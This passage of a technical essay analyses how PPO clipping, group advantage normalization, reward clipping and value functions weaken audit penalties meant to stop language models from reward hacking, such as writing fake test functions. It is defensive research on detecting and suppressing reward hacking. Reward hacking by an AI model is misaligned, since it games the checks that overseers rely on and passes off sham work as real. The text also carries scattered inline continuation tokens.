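f = ln 1.2 / (ln 1.2 − ln 0.8) = 0.182 / 0.405 = 0.45.

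The trainer therefore has to catch a hack in at least 45% of batches to stop hacking from growing. This threshold does not depend on the size of the penalty, so dividing the penalty by the audit probability no longer helps.

With hacks at 5% of responses, only 23% of batches in the running example contain a catch. Hacking would compound at about 9% per batch until it reached roughly 12% of responses. At that level, 45% of batches contain a catch, so hacking would hover around 12%. A penalty of 1,000 would not change this level. An audit probability of 10% would lower it to about 2.3%.

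One catch can lower the whole habit by about 20%, even when a dozen uncaught hacks in the same batch reinforce it, provided that the hacks depend on much the same weights. If the uncaught hacks push the caught token's ratio back above 0.8, clipping stops and the huge penalty applies again, which keeps the ratio close to 0.8. If hacks on different problems have little in common, one catch does less and the trainer needs more catches.

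The less realistic assumption is that ordinary batches reach the upper limit. If hacking grew by 2% in a batch without a catch and still fell by 20% in a batch with one, catches in about 8% of batches would be enough to stop hacking from growing. So the 45% figure applies to training that reuses each batch heavily or has a high learning rate, and I would not expect it in a typical language-model run.

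Some trainers also set different clipping widths above and below 1. An upper limit of 1.28 with a lower limit of 0.8 would raise the required share from 45% to 53%, because the probability of uncaught hacks could rise further in each batch.

### How a ratio gets past the limit

Schulman and colleagues describe the clip as removing the incentive for the ratio to leave the range, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the same account. The ratio can still leave the range. A token's probability can change even when its own gradient is zero, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

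A single step can also overshoot the clipping range, because the trainer computes the gradient while the ratio is still inside the range and then takes the whole step. In the table, a penalty of 1,000 moves the ratio from 1 to 0.392 in one update, and the clip acts only afterward. Very large penalties therefore keep some of their extra effect, but it comes in one large step that also lowers the probability of any legitimate code in the response.

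Momentum also carries updates past the clipping limit. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove this for Adam in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. When a token's probability ratio reaches the limit, the gradient from its advantage becomes zero, but the running average of earlier gradients keeps moving the weights in the same direction. At the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, nine-tenths of a penalty's effect on the weights can come after the token is clipped, much of it during later batches.

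Fontana and colleagues conclude that the policy cannot correct itself until the trainer samples new responses. That follows if every advantage gradient from the batch has vanished. In most batches, though, some tokens are still inside their clipping range, and their gradients can move the policy back.

This leakage is partly helpful for a rare penalty, since it preserves some of the effect that clipping would have removed. But it depends on the optimizer's settings and the rest of the batch, so it doesn't restore the match with a full audit.

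How often the clip takes effect also depends on the learning rate. On simulated robotics tasks, Garg and colleagues found that with a small learning rate, PPO stayed about as close to the old policy without its clips as with them. Even in such a run, a penalty of 100 could push the probability ratio to the clip limit, while ordinary advantages would leave it far from the limit.

### Penalized tokens that have become more likely

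The clip can also fail to limit a penalty. When the advantage is negative, the gradient A r ∇log π grows in proportion to r, with no upper bound. The ratio seldom gets far above 1 if the trainer uses a batch immediately, but slow audits make large ratios more likely.

Suppose an expert takes an hour to check a response while the trainer keeps updating the model on other responses. The model starts writing fake test functions more often, and the probability of the token that opens one rises from 1% to 10%. When the verdict arrives, that token has a ratio of 10 and a push of 10 × −93.25 = −932.5. The factor of 10 is a legitimate importance weight, since the current model produces the token ten times as often, but it multiplies a penalty that the trainer has already multiplied by 50.

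Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem when training a program to play one-on-one matches in the video game Honor of Kings. Their system used 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics processors, and its data came from many earlier policies, some of them far from the current one. Their remedy, dual clipping, adds a second limit for negative advantages:

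L = max( min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), c A ),

where c is a constant greater than 1. Once r exceeds c, L stays at cA and its gradient is zero.

Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, have since used dual clipping with c = 3 to train a language model to solve mathematics problems in fewer words. In the running example, c = 3 would limit the push on a token to 3 × 93.25, or about 280.

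Beyond the limit, the push is zero rather than 280, so dual clipping discards audit penalties for the hacks that have spread fastest since sampling. If the opening token of a fake test function had become ten times as likely, for example, that token would get no direct penalty, and most of the expert's hour would be wasted. A trainer can avoid this by holding each batch until its audits are finished, which keeps the ratios at 1 for the first update but slows training.

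### Ratios for tokens and for whole responses

A hack may depend on one token, such as the one that begins a fake test function, while the rest of the response is ordinary code. It therefore matters whether the clip applies to each token or to the whole response. Most of the ten GRPO-related methods that Fontana and colleagues compare use a separate ratio for each token. GCPO multiplies the token ratios to get one ratio for the whole response, and GSPO takes their geometric mean.

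The table shows the difference for a 600-token response in which the decisive token's probability has halved and the other tokens' probabilities have not changed.

| Kind of ratio | Value | Effect of a lower limit of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.5 for the decisive token, 1 for the others | The push stops on the decisive token only |
| Whole response | 0.5 | The push stops on all 600 tokens |
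| Geometric mean | 0.999 | The push continues on all 600 tokens |

Per-token clipping stops penalizing the decisive token once its ratio falls below 0.8, but the other 599 tokens keep an advantage of −93.25. Further updates then mostly discourage the legitimate code around the hack. Honest solutions in the same group reinforce similar code, but their advantage is only +6.75.

A whole-response ratio avoids this because clipping it stops the gradient for every token at once. However, small changes in the probabilities of many tokens can trigger clipping before the decisive token's probability has changed much. If each of the 600 tokens became 0.04% less likely, the response's ratio would fall below 0.8.

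The geometric mean has the opposite problem. At a clip width of 0.2 it hardly ever reaches the limit, so the penalty keeps its full force, but the model loses the protection against large changes. A width of 0.001 would be barely narrow enough to stop the push in the example.

Other methods keep a token's gradient where a per-token clip would have removed it. CISPO uses the ratio only as a fixed weight on the token's log-probability, and it caps that weight instead of dropping the token. A caught hack's tokens therefore still get a gradient when their ratio is below 0.8, though it shrinks as the ratio falls. If an audit arrives late and the ratio is very high, the cap reduces the gradient without removing it. For rare penalties, this seems a better design than dual clipping. GPG uses the log-probability without the ratio.

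Fontana and colleagues suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, because GRPO and similar methods also converge with a single update per batch, where the clip is inactive. This is a fair argument for training with one update, but it doesn't show that clipping is unnecessary when a trainer makes many updates from each batch.

Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing the clip with a term that lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the old one. The token's probability then settles where the gain from moving further no longer exceeds the added reduction. A larger penalty shifts that point, so the penalty's size still matters after many updates. On their seven robotics tasks, the best version of this method scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping, but none of those tasks involved a rare penalty.

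### Clipping as protection against outliers

Schulman and colleagues presented the clip as a way to keep each new policy close to the old one. Garg and colleagues proposed a different explanation for its success, based on outliers. They measured PPO's gradients on eight simulated robotics tasks and found that the gradients became more heavy-tailed during training, meaning extreme values were far more common than under a normal distribution.

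At the first update from a batch, when all ratios were 1, the outliers came from the advantages, mainly the negative ones. Over later updates, the ratios added more outliers. PPO's clips largely offset the outliers from the ratios but not those from the advantages. A scaled penalty is an extreme negative advantage, so ratio clipping does not directly address it.

Garg and colleagues then limited the negative advantages, using a threshold tuned for each task, and results improved on five of the eight tasks. They also replaced PPO's clips with a robust average. They split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block and took a kind of median of the block averages. This method did nearly as well as standard PPO on seven tasks.

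Both remedies would be dangerous for audits. Garg and colleagues trace the extreme negative advantages partly to a value function that overestimated some actions, so limiting those advantages may have removed errors. A scaled audit penalty, however, is an outlier by design, and the average is correct only if the outlier counts in full. If a batch of 256 responses were split into eight blocks and contained one caught hack, seven blocks would reinforce hacking and one would strongly discourage it, so the median would stay close to the seven.

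### Clipping in the audited runs

Li and colleagues' experiments hardly test ratio clipping. They made one update per batch in LeetCode, so clipping had no effect, and two in Countdown-Code, where it could affect only the second. They don't report how many tokens reached the clipping limit, and they left clipping out of their analysis of single updates.

In the Countdown-Code runs, which used two updates, clipping could at most have halved the effective penalty, from a target of 2 to a target of 1. The run with a target of 1 left far more hacking than the run with a target of 2, so clipping probably removed well under half of the penalty. This evidence is indirect, and the scaled penalty in the run with a target of 2 was only 7.1. A penalty of 100 would reach the clipping limit much sooner.

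The number of updates per batch varies widely between fields. Garg and colleagues made ten passes through each batch in robotics, so clipping could take effect many times. Chen and colleagues make one pass through each batch in their language-model training. A trainer who wants the size of a scaled penalty to affect training can also make one pass and apply a single update in it, but this requires generating more text for the same number of updates.

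## What advantage normalization does to a rare large penalty

Unlike ratio clipping, standard-deviation normalization affects even the first update from each batch, because the trainer divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation before making any update. A caught hack then gets almost the same advantage whether its penalty is 20 or 1,000, so scaling the penalty by 1/p has very little effect.

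Dividing by the spread of rewards isn't linear, so the proof for scaled penalties no longer holds. A penalty moves the hack further from the group mean, but it also widens that spread. The table shows this for the group with one hack, seven honest solutions and eight failures, when an audit catches the hack.

| Penalty | Standard deviation of the group | Centered advantage of the hack | Normalized advantage of the hack |
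|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | −1.375 | −2.22 |
| 20 | 4.9 | −18.25 | −3.73 |
| 100 | 24.9 | −93.25 | −3.75 |
| 1,000 | 250 | −937 | −3.75 |

At an audit probability of 2%, the hack's normalized advantage is +0.97 in the 49 cases out of 50 where it is not audited and −3.75 in the one where it is. The average is +0.87, compared with −2.22 if every case were audited. Training with 2% audits therefore reinforces this hack almost as strongly as training with no audits.

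Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the sign of an advantage matters most. Normalization never changes an advantage's sign within a group, because the standard deviation is positive. But it can change the sign of the average advantage over many audits, as it does here.

### The limit on a normalized advantage

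Li and colleagues prove that in a group of K responses, no normalized advantage can be further from zero than (K − 1)/√K. Write e_i for the reward of response i minus the group mean, and σ for the group's standard deviation. These deviations add up to zero, so e_i is minus the sum of all the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of K − 1 numbers is at most K − 1 times the sum of their squares:

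e_i² ≤ (K − 1) × (sum of the other squared deviations).

By the definition of σ, all K squared deviations add up to (K − 1)σ², so the others add up to (K − 1)σ² − e_i². Substituting this and collecting the terms in e_i gives

K e_i² ≤ (K − 1)² σ²,

|e_i| / σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K.

The limit is 2.47 for a group of 8, 3.75 for a group of 16 and about 15.9 for a group of 256. It is slightly higher, √(K − 1), in programs that divide by K instead of K − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which gives 3.87 for a group of 16. The proof requires no assumptions about the rewards, so the limit holds for a penalty of any size.

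It also sets a minimum audit probability. In the group above, the hack's average advantage is negative only if

3.75 p > 0.97 (1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 20%. If the hack is the only response in its group that passes, its advantage without an audit is already +3.75, so the trainer would have to audit it more than half the time. A larger penalty can't lower either figure.

### The other responses in the group

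As the penalty grows, the advantage of every other response in the group approaches 1/√K, or +0.25 for a group of 16. With a penalty of 100, each honest solution gets +0.27 and each failure gets +0.23. A second hack that escaped the audit would also get about +0.27. Catching one hack therefore rewards the other, though less than it would be rewarded in an unaudited group.

The penalty also removes most of the group's training signal for solving the problem, because it reduces the difference between the normalized advantages of an honest solution and a failure from 1.94 to 0.04.

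Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, use a form of the centered update that explains this loss. Up to a constant factor, the update is the average of

½ (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j)

over all pairs of responses, where r is the reward and s is the gradient of the response's log-probability. A group of 16 has 120 pairs. A penalty on one hack changes only the 15 pairs that include it, so every comparison between an honest solution and a failure keeps its full strength. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks all 120.

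Nomand and colleagues use inverse-probability weighting for a different purpose, to reduce the computation needed to generate long responses. Their trainer starts a group of responses, finishes a random selection of them, and divides each pair's contribution by the probability of finishing both. They prove that the result is unbiased for the centered update, but their proof excludes ratio clipping and division by a random standard deviation. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so weighting the numerator correctly doesn't guarantee an unbiased result when the denominator is also random.

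A random denominator can still be useful. When Nomand and colleagues divided by the sum of the weights, the error of the gradient estimate fell slightly, from 0.145 to 0.139, but accuracy also fell, from 49.2% to 48.8%. A scaled audit penalty is much worse because it can make the denominator fifty times larger.

### Dividing by the standard deviation of the batch

Some trainers normalize over the whole batch instead of each group. In a batch of 256 responses, a caught hack can then get an advantage as low as about −15.9, instead of −3.75. But the penalty also weakens the signal from all 16 prompts, not just the one with the caught hack.

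Suppose half the batch passes. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.5, so the normalized advantages of a pass and a failure differ by 2. One penalty of 100 raises the standard deviation to 6.2 and reduces that difference to 0.16, less than a tenth of its usual size, for that update.

On average, training still reinforces hacking. In a batch with 13 hacks and no catch, the hacks' advantages add up to about +13. One catch makes the total about −14. Only 23% of batches with 13 hacks contain a catch, so the average total is about +6.5, compared with −31 under a full audit.

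### Four hacks and four failures

Normalization also does damage at audit probabilities much higher than the extreme case of 2%. Li and colleagues give an example at 28%, using a Countdown-Code group of eight with four hacks and four failures. A pass gets a reward of 1.2, a failure gets 0.2, and the scaled penalty lowers a caught hack's reward to −5.94.

If the trainer catches one of the four hacks, that hack has a normalized advantage of −2.42, each uncaught hack has +0.59, and each failure has +0.17. The table gives the group's hack mass for every possible number of catches.

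| Hacks caught | Probability | Centered hack mass | Normalized hack mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

With centered advantages, each catch lowers the hack mass by the same amount, and the average change equals that of a full audit with the reflected penalty. With normalization, the first catch lowers the hack mass by 0.55 and each later one by only about 0.13. The average change is +0.016, compared with −0.468 for a full audit and +0.468 for no audit, so the audits only cancel the reward for hacking.

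Lower audit probabilities make the result worse. Li and colleagues show that if a group has h hacks, partial audits can change its average hack mass by at most

2C × (1 − (1 − p)^h), where C = √(h(K − h)(K − 1)/K³).

The term in brackets is the probability of catching at least one hack, and 2C is the most that any catch could change the hack mass. As p approaches zero, catches become rarer but their effect can't exceed 2C, so the average hack mass approaches its value without an audit. A centered advantage doesn't have this problem, because the scaled penalty grows in exact proportion to the rarity of catches. In this group, C is 0.468, so at an audit probability of 2% the average hack mass would stay above +0.39 whatever the penalty.

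### Training with a normalized penalty

Li and colleagues trained Countdown-Code models using the scaled penalty with and without group normalization. In the last ten steps, hacks made up 19.06% of responses with normalization and 0.82% without it.

There was only one run of each kind, but the large difference between them is in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Normalization weakened the correction without making it useless. The unnormalized run had the stronger correction but gave fewer correct answers late in training, 38.7% compared with 42.5%.

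Two LeetCode runs tested other ways to strengthen a correction when low-pass audits covered only 10% of passes. In one run, Li and colleagues lowered a caught hack's reward to −11.5 instead of −2.5, a penalty of 15 instead of 6. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose back to 10.2% in steps 36 to 40. When they continued training with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps.

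The heavier penalty added little because normalization removed most of the increase. If every pass in an audited group is a hack and every other response is an ordinary failure, hack rewards of −2.5 and −11.5 give nearly the same normalized advantages. In a group with four hacks, four honest solutions and eight failures, the heavier penalty moves each hack's advantage only from −1.37 to −1.64, but it also narrows the advantage gap between honest solutions and failures from 1.37 to 0.50.

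The other run was the hybrid that multiplied advantage changes by 3.1 after normalization and reduced late hacking to 0.04%. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, the reflected penalty moves a hack's normalized advantage from +1.68 to −1.68, a change of −3.35. Multiplying that change by 3.1 and adding it to the original +1.68 gives a final advantage of −8.7, well past the limit of −3.75.

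The comparison supports scaling after normalization, though it again includes only one run of each kind. It doesn't fully explain why hacking returned under the heavier penalty. The hack mass was still negative at step 40 of that run, and Li and colleagues had predicted from that value that hacking would stay below 10%.

### Whole groups or single responses

Auditing whole groups and auditing single responses at the same rate have the same average effect with centered advantages, but with normalization either can do better, depending on the penalty. Li and colleagues calculate the average hack mass for a LeetCode group of 16 with eight hacks, two honest solutions and six failures, at an audit probability of 40%. The hack mass without an audit is +0.375.

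| Reward for a caught hack | Whole-group audits | Single-response audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.116 | +0.132 |
| −11.5 | +0.033 | −0.149 |

When a caught hack gets −11.5, the first catch lowers the group's hack mass from +0.375 to +0.025. Auditing single responses catches at least one hack in 98% of such groups, so nearly every group gets most of the benefit. Auditing whole groups leaves 60% of them unaudited, and in the rest, catches after the first add much less.

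When a caught hack gets a reward of 0, slightly less than an ordinary failure's 0.5, one catch has only a small effect. A whole-group audit that catches all eight hacks moves their rewards close to those of the failures, so the standard deviation is 1.15, compared with 1.61 if the trainer catches only four. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, so the smaller value increases the effect of each penalty.

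Training runs matched the calculation for the heavy penalty. Averaged over 40 steps, the share of hacks was about 29 percentage points lower with single-response audits than with whole-group audits in both seeds. With a reward of 0, whole-group audits did better by 0.1 to 2.4 points in three seeds, a difference that could be due to chance. The two experiments also used different numbers of prompts per batch.

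The heavy-penalty runs are a second test of the scaled penalty under normalization. Dividing the ordinary LeetCode penalty of 6 by an audit probability of 40% gives 15, which lowers the reward for a pass from 3.5 to −11.5. With single-response audits, this penalty suppressed hacking in one seed, but hacking rose to 13.7% in the other. So a scaled penalty can work with normalization when audits are frequent, though not reliably.

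### When one draw decides for the whole group

Whole-group audits make penalties depend on each other, since the trainer catches either all the hacks in a group or none. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) studies the same kind of dependence in programs that save and reuse tool call results.

In Gupta's main example, a model chooses between an action that always earns 0.9 and a tool call that earns 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Training should favor the first action, because the tool call earns only 0.8 on average. Gupta compares making a separate tool call for each response with making a single call whose result the whole group shares. Each response has the same chance of success either way. The table gives the average update for two group sizes. A positive number means that training favors the worse action.

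| Group size | Separate calls, normalized | Shared call, normalized | Centered, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

A group that shares one result contains only two different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them and leaves only its sign. The tool call earns a reward above 0.9 in 80% of groups, so training favors it, even though it loses far more when it fails than it gains when it succeeds.

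Whole-group audits make hacking a similar gamble. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, an audit probability of 2% means that the hacks score higher than the failures 98% of the time. For any penalty that puts a caught hack below a failure, the average normalized push toward hacking is therefore 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 times its size without audits. At an audit probability of 28%, it is 0.44 times that size, which is why Li and colleagues get +0.206 instead of +0.468 when they apply such audits to their group of four hacks and four failures.

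Larger groups don't help, because all the responses in a group still depend on one draw. Gupta shows that the variance of the normalized update stays above a fixed level however large the group is, and only averaging over more groups reduces it. His exact calculations on a two-action model show that normalization can reverse an update even when every reward has the right distribution, but they don't measure how often this happens in language-model training. The first row of the table also shows that separate draws don't always prevent a reversal.

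### Why trainers normalize

Despite these problems, dividing by the standard deviation is useful because it makes the size of an update independent of the reward's scale. A pass earns 3 more than an ordinary failure in LeetCode and 1 more in Countdown-Code. Normalization removes that difference, so the trainer doesn't have to adjust the learning rate for it.

Normalization also evens out the updates from different prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when rewards are 1 or 0, the normalized update from a prompt is the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. Without normalization, the standard deviation is squared.

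| Correct responses out of 16 | Multiplier with normalization | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With normalization, a prompt with one correct response gets about half the weight of one with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, compared with less than a quarter without normalization. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that normalized training improved performance on the hardest prompts, while training without normalization stalled on them.

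Normalization also helps an audit by enlarging small penalties. A trainer who uses a moderate penalty and audits whole groups loses little by normalizing.

### Why some trainers drop the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the extra weight that normalization gives to some prompts and calls it a question-level difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses centered advantages and also removes a separate division by response length.

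Bay and Yearick show that, in large groups, normalization changes the objective from a prompt's success rate q to 2 arcsin √q. This gives a small improvement in q a weight of 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%, and rises again for very easy prompts. On a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates, normalization would raise the share of training pressure on the most extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

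Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose, since a trainer may well want more weight on hard problems. But the same weighting applies to hacks. A hack that is the only pass among 16 responses has a centered advantage 1.9 times as large as a hack in a group where half the responses pass. With normalization, its advantage is 3.9 times as large. Normalization therefore gives extra reinforcement to uncaught hacks on hard problems, where hacking is most attractive.

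A very small standard deviation can also make updates unstable, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. If 15 responses have the same reward and one differs by 0.01, normalization gives that difference as much weight as a difference of 1. Groups with identical rewards still contribute nothing. On a hard prompt, only the luckier groups contain a correct answer, so the groups that contribute overstate the model's success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that normalization rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

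The difference in weight between prompts may be modest in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that normalization multiplied the advantages in groups of eight by an average of 2.84 for a set of hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones. The two sets differed more in how often they produced a usable update, which was on 2.1 steps per run for the hard prompts and 5.3 for the easy ones.

In Countdown-Code, the low-pass models trained without dividing by the standard deviation were more accurate, but they also generated 18% to 30% more text during training and used 5% to 11% more audits. In one seed, 18.7% of the test answers were unreadable, nearly all because they hit the length limit, compared with 0.2% for the normalized model. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but the extra length came from removing the division and not from the other change in Dr. GRPO, since both versions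 used the same rule for weighting tokens.

Whether to normalize is an easier choice for a scaled penalty than for training in general, because centered advantages match a full audit on average and normalized ones don't. A trainer who still wants to divide by the standard deviation can correct the advantages afterward, as in the group correction, or calculate the standard deviation from the check's rewards before subtracting any audit penalties. In the running example, that standard deviation is 0.52 whether or not the trainer catches the hack, so the average still matches a full audit that uses the same divisor. The second method fails when every response passes the check, because the standard deviation is then zero.

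### Normalizing the penalty separately

Another option is to treat the cheap check and the audit as two rewards. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a method for training with several rewards. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and normalizes the total, which can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this reward collapse. GDPO instead normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalizes the sum over the batch.

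In the group with one caught hack, the check's reward gives a normalized advantage of +0.97 to each pass and −0.97 to each failure. The penalty gives −3.75 to the hack and +0.25 to each other response. Before the batch step, the two advantages sum to −2.78 for the hack, +1.22 for an honest solution and −0.72 for a failure. Honest solutions and failures still differ by 1.94, so a catch no longer hides the difference between them.

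However, GDPO removes the effect of the penalty's size. If only one hack in a group is caught, the penalty contributes −3.75 to its advantage whether the trainer subtracts 2 or 100. At an audit probability of 2%, a hack's average advantage is +0.89, no better than under ordinary group normalization.

The trainer could restore the scale by giving the penalty a weight of 1/p after normalizing it. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such weights in a version of GDPO used to train a judge model with four rewards. The paper notes that a reward contributes nothing when all the responses score alike on it, as they would on the audit penalty in any group without a catch. With a weight of 50 on the penalty, the average for the lone hack would be −2.78, the same as under a full audit. If groups can contain several hacks, the trainer would have to audit whole groups for the averages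 to match.

The final step, which normalizes advantages across the batch, would undo the weighting. After weighting, the caught hack has an advantage of about −187, which raises the batch's standard deviation to about 12. Dividing by that standard deviation reduces the hack's advantage to about −15 in size and shrinks the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers to 0.16, so the trainer would have to skip the batch step as well.

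## Limits on rewards, gradients and optimizer steps

A trainer who uses centered advantages and makes one update per batch avoids ratio clipping and normalization, but other limits can still remove most of a scaled penalty. These limits apply to the reward before the trainer computes advantages, to the gradient, or to the optimizer's step.

### Reward clipping

If the trainer raises every reward below −C to −C, a hack still earns 1 when no audit reaches it and earns −C when one does. Its average reward is

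(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−C) = 1 − p(1 + C).

In the running example with C = 10, a hack's average reward is 0.78 instead of −1. The clip leaves only 11 of the 100 points of penalty, so a hack still gets far more on average than an honest failure, which gets 0. Raising the target penalty doesn't help, because the clip removes everything beyond −10.

| Lowest reward allowed | Average reward of a hack at p = 2% | Hacking beats failing below | Clip has no effect from |
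|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.96 | 50% | 100% |
| −10 | 0.78 | 9% | 18% |
| −50 | −0.02 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| −99 | −1 | 1% | 2% |

The last two columns are audit probabilities. An audit probability of 18% or more keeps the scaled penalty at 11 or less, which fits within a limit of −10.

### A habit from Atari games

Reward clipping became common through programs that learned to play Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same settings for seven games whose scores differed greatly. During training, every positive reward was replaced with 1 and every negative one with −1, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. According to the paper, this could also hurt performance because it removes the difference between large and small rewards.

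In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, which reward clipping reduces to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that a program trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it gets rewards instead of their sum. That suits many Atari games, and clipping gave a higher mean score than the alternatives in the experiments in *Return-based Scaling* (2021). But scaled penalties work only because their size makes up for their rarity, and clipping removes that size.

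PopArt, the alternative that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the value function's targets. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. The agent's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. A similar agent without PopArt barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and stayed near 0% with unclipped rewards.

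Later Atari agents mostly compressed large values, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Compression would also weaken an audit penalty. A typical formula adds 1 to a reward's size, takes the square root and subtracts 1, so −99 becomes −9 and 1 becomes 0.41. With this formula, a hack in the running example would earn +0.23 on average, more than a failure.

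*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on human feedback, used the standard Atari set-up, which clips rewards to between −1 and 1. It also scaled its learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05.

Current libraries differ in whether and how they limit rewards. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* gives that language-model training library's default range for raw rewards as −10 to 10. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists no such setting. Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, has an optional wrapper that rescales rewards and then clips them to between −10 and 10. A forum answer in *PPO.train incorrect result* describes a stricter option in RLlib, another general library, that replaces each reward with its sign.

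A trainer who adds scaled penalties in OpenRLHF therefore needs to widen the default reward range. The default range would not have clipped the scaled penalty that Li and colleagues used in Countdown-Code, which left a caught hack with a reward of −5.94. With an audit probability of 10% instead of 28%, the same target penalty would have lowered that reward to −18.8, and clipping would have removed almost half of the scaled penalty.

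### Running reward scaling

The wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 divides each reward by a running standard deviation, which it updates before the division. If every response is a separate episode with one reward, this is the standard deviation of the rewards so far.

Suppose the first catch comes in the tenth batch of the running example, after about 2,560 responses, half of which passed. The running standard deviation jumps from 0.5 to about 2. An honest solution's scaled reward falls from 2 to about 0.5 and stays low until enough new rewards dilute the outlier. The caught hack's scaled reward is −49, which the wrapper raises to −10.

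Over a long run with a steady hack rate, about one response in a thousand gets −99, and the standard deviation settles near 3.2. After scaling and clipping, an uncaught hack earns 0.31 and a caught one −10, so a hack averages +0.11. Without the clip it would average −0.31, because dividing every reward by the same number preserves their relative sizes. Running scaling therefore harms a scaled penalty much less than group normalization does, provided that catches are regular and no clip follows.

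### The learned value estimate

In PPO, a huge penalty also disturbs the baseline, which comes from a value function that GRPO doesn't have. The value function is usually trained to reduce its squared error, so each reward contributes a gradient proportional to the error. If the prediction is 0.5, a pass has an error of 0.5 and a caught hack has an error of 99.5, so the caught hack's gradient is 199 times as large.

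If this lowers the value function's prediction for other prompts to −4.5, a pass on those prompts has an advantage of +5.5 and a failure has +4.5. An uncaught hack also gets +5.5, the same as an honest solution. The prediction error adds noise but doesn't bias the average gradient, because the baseline still doesn't depend on the response. However, the error lasts until the value function recovers, whereas a distorted group mean affects only one group.

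*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) gives an example of how much reward scale can matter when a program learns a value function. Its experiment multiplied all rewards in a simple game called Catch by 1,000. A2C, a standard method, scored 0.002 on the enlarged rewards, compared with 0.993 at the normal scale. Adding PopArt raised the score on the enlarged rewards to 0.996. When the rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, both versions stayed near random play. This experiment changed every reward, so it is only indirect evidence about a rare penalty.

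PopArt does limit the effect of a single outlier on the value function. It updates its scale before learning from a new target, and van Hasselt and colleagues prove that no rescaled target can then exceed

√((1 − β)/β),

where β is the weight of the newest target in the running statistics. This limit is about 100 for β = 0.0001 and 10 for β = 0.01, whatever the size of the penalty.

An accurate value function could even help a scaled penalty. In PPO, the setting λ controls how much a token's advantage depends on the final reward and how much on changes in the predicted reward. At λ = 0, the advantage of the token that opens a fake test function is the prediction after that token minus the prediction before it. If the prediction before the token is 0.5 and the value function has learned that such responses earn −1 on average, the token's advantage is about −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 in every hack, audited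 or not.

At Hugging Face's default of λ = 0.95, nearly the same is true if the fake function begins well before the end, because a surprise in the final reward counts for only 0.6% of its size at a token 100 positions earlier. At OpenRLHF's default of λ = 1, the surprise counts in full at every earlier token, so this benefit disappears.

The expected reward of −1 is hard to learn because each reward is either 1 or −99. Even after 200 hacks, about four of them caught, the average reward has a standard error of about 1.

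Value clipping makes this harder. In its usual form, the value function stops learning from a token once the prediction has moved a set distance toward its target during the updates from one batch. The default distance is 0.2 in Hugging Face's trainer and 0.5 in OpenRLHF. Clipping keeps a single catch from moving the baseline too far, but it also removes most of the information about the penalty's size. If every batch reached the limit, one caught hack would lower the prediction by 0.2, and the other 49 hacks would pull it back toward 1. As with ratio clipping, the limit does not affect the first update from a batch.

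### Gradient-norm clipping

Hugging Face's PPO trainer limits the gradient's length to 1 by default, the same limit Li and colleagues used in their runs. Clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so a batch with a caught hack still discourages hacking. But clipping also shrinks the useful signal from every other response in the batch.

A simplified case has one direction for solving problems and another, at right angles to it, for hacking. The batch contains 13 hacks, each in a group with seven honest solutions and eight failures. When no hack is caught, the gradient is +0.8 toward solving and +0.2 toward hacking. The calculation ignores the noise that catching a hack adds to the other responses in its group.

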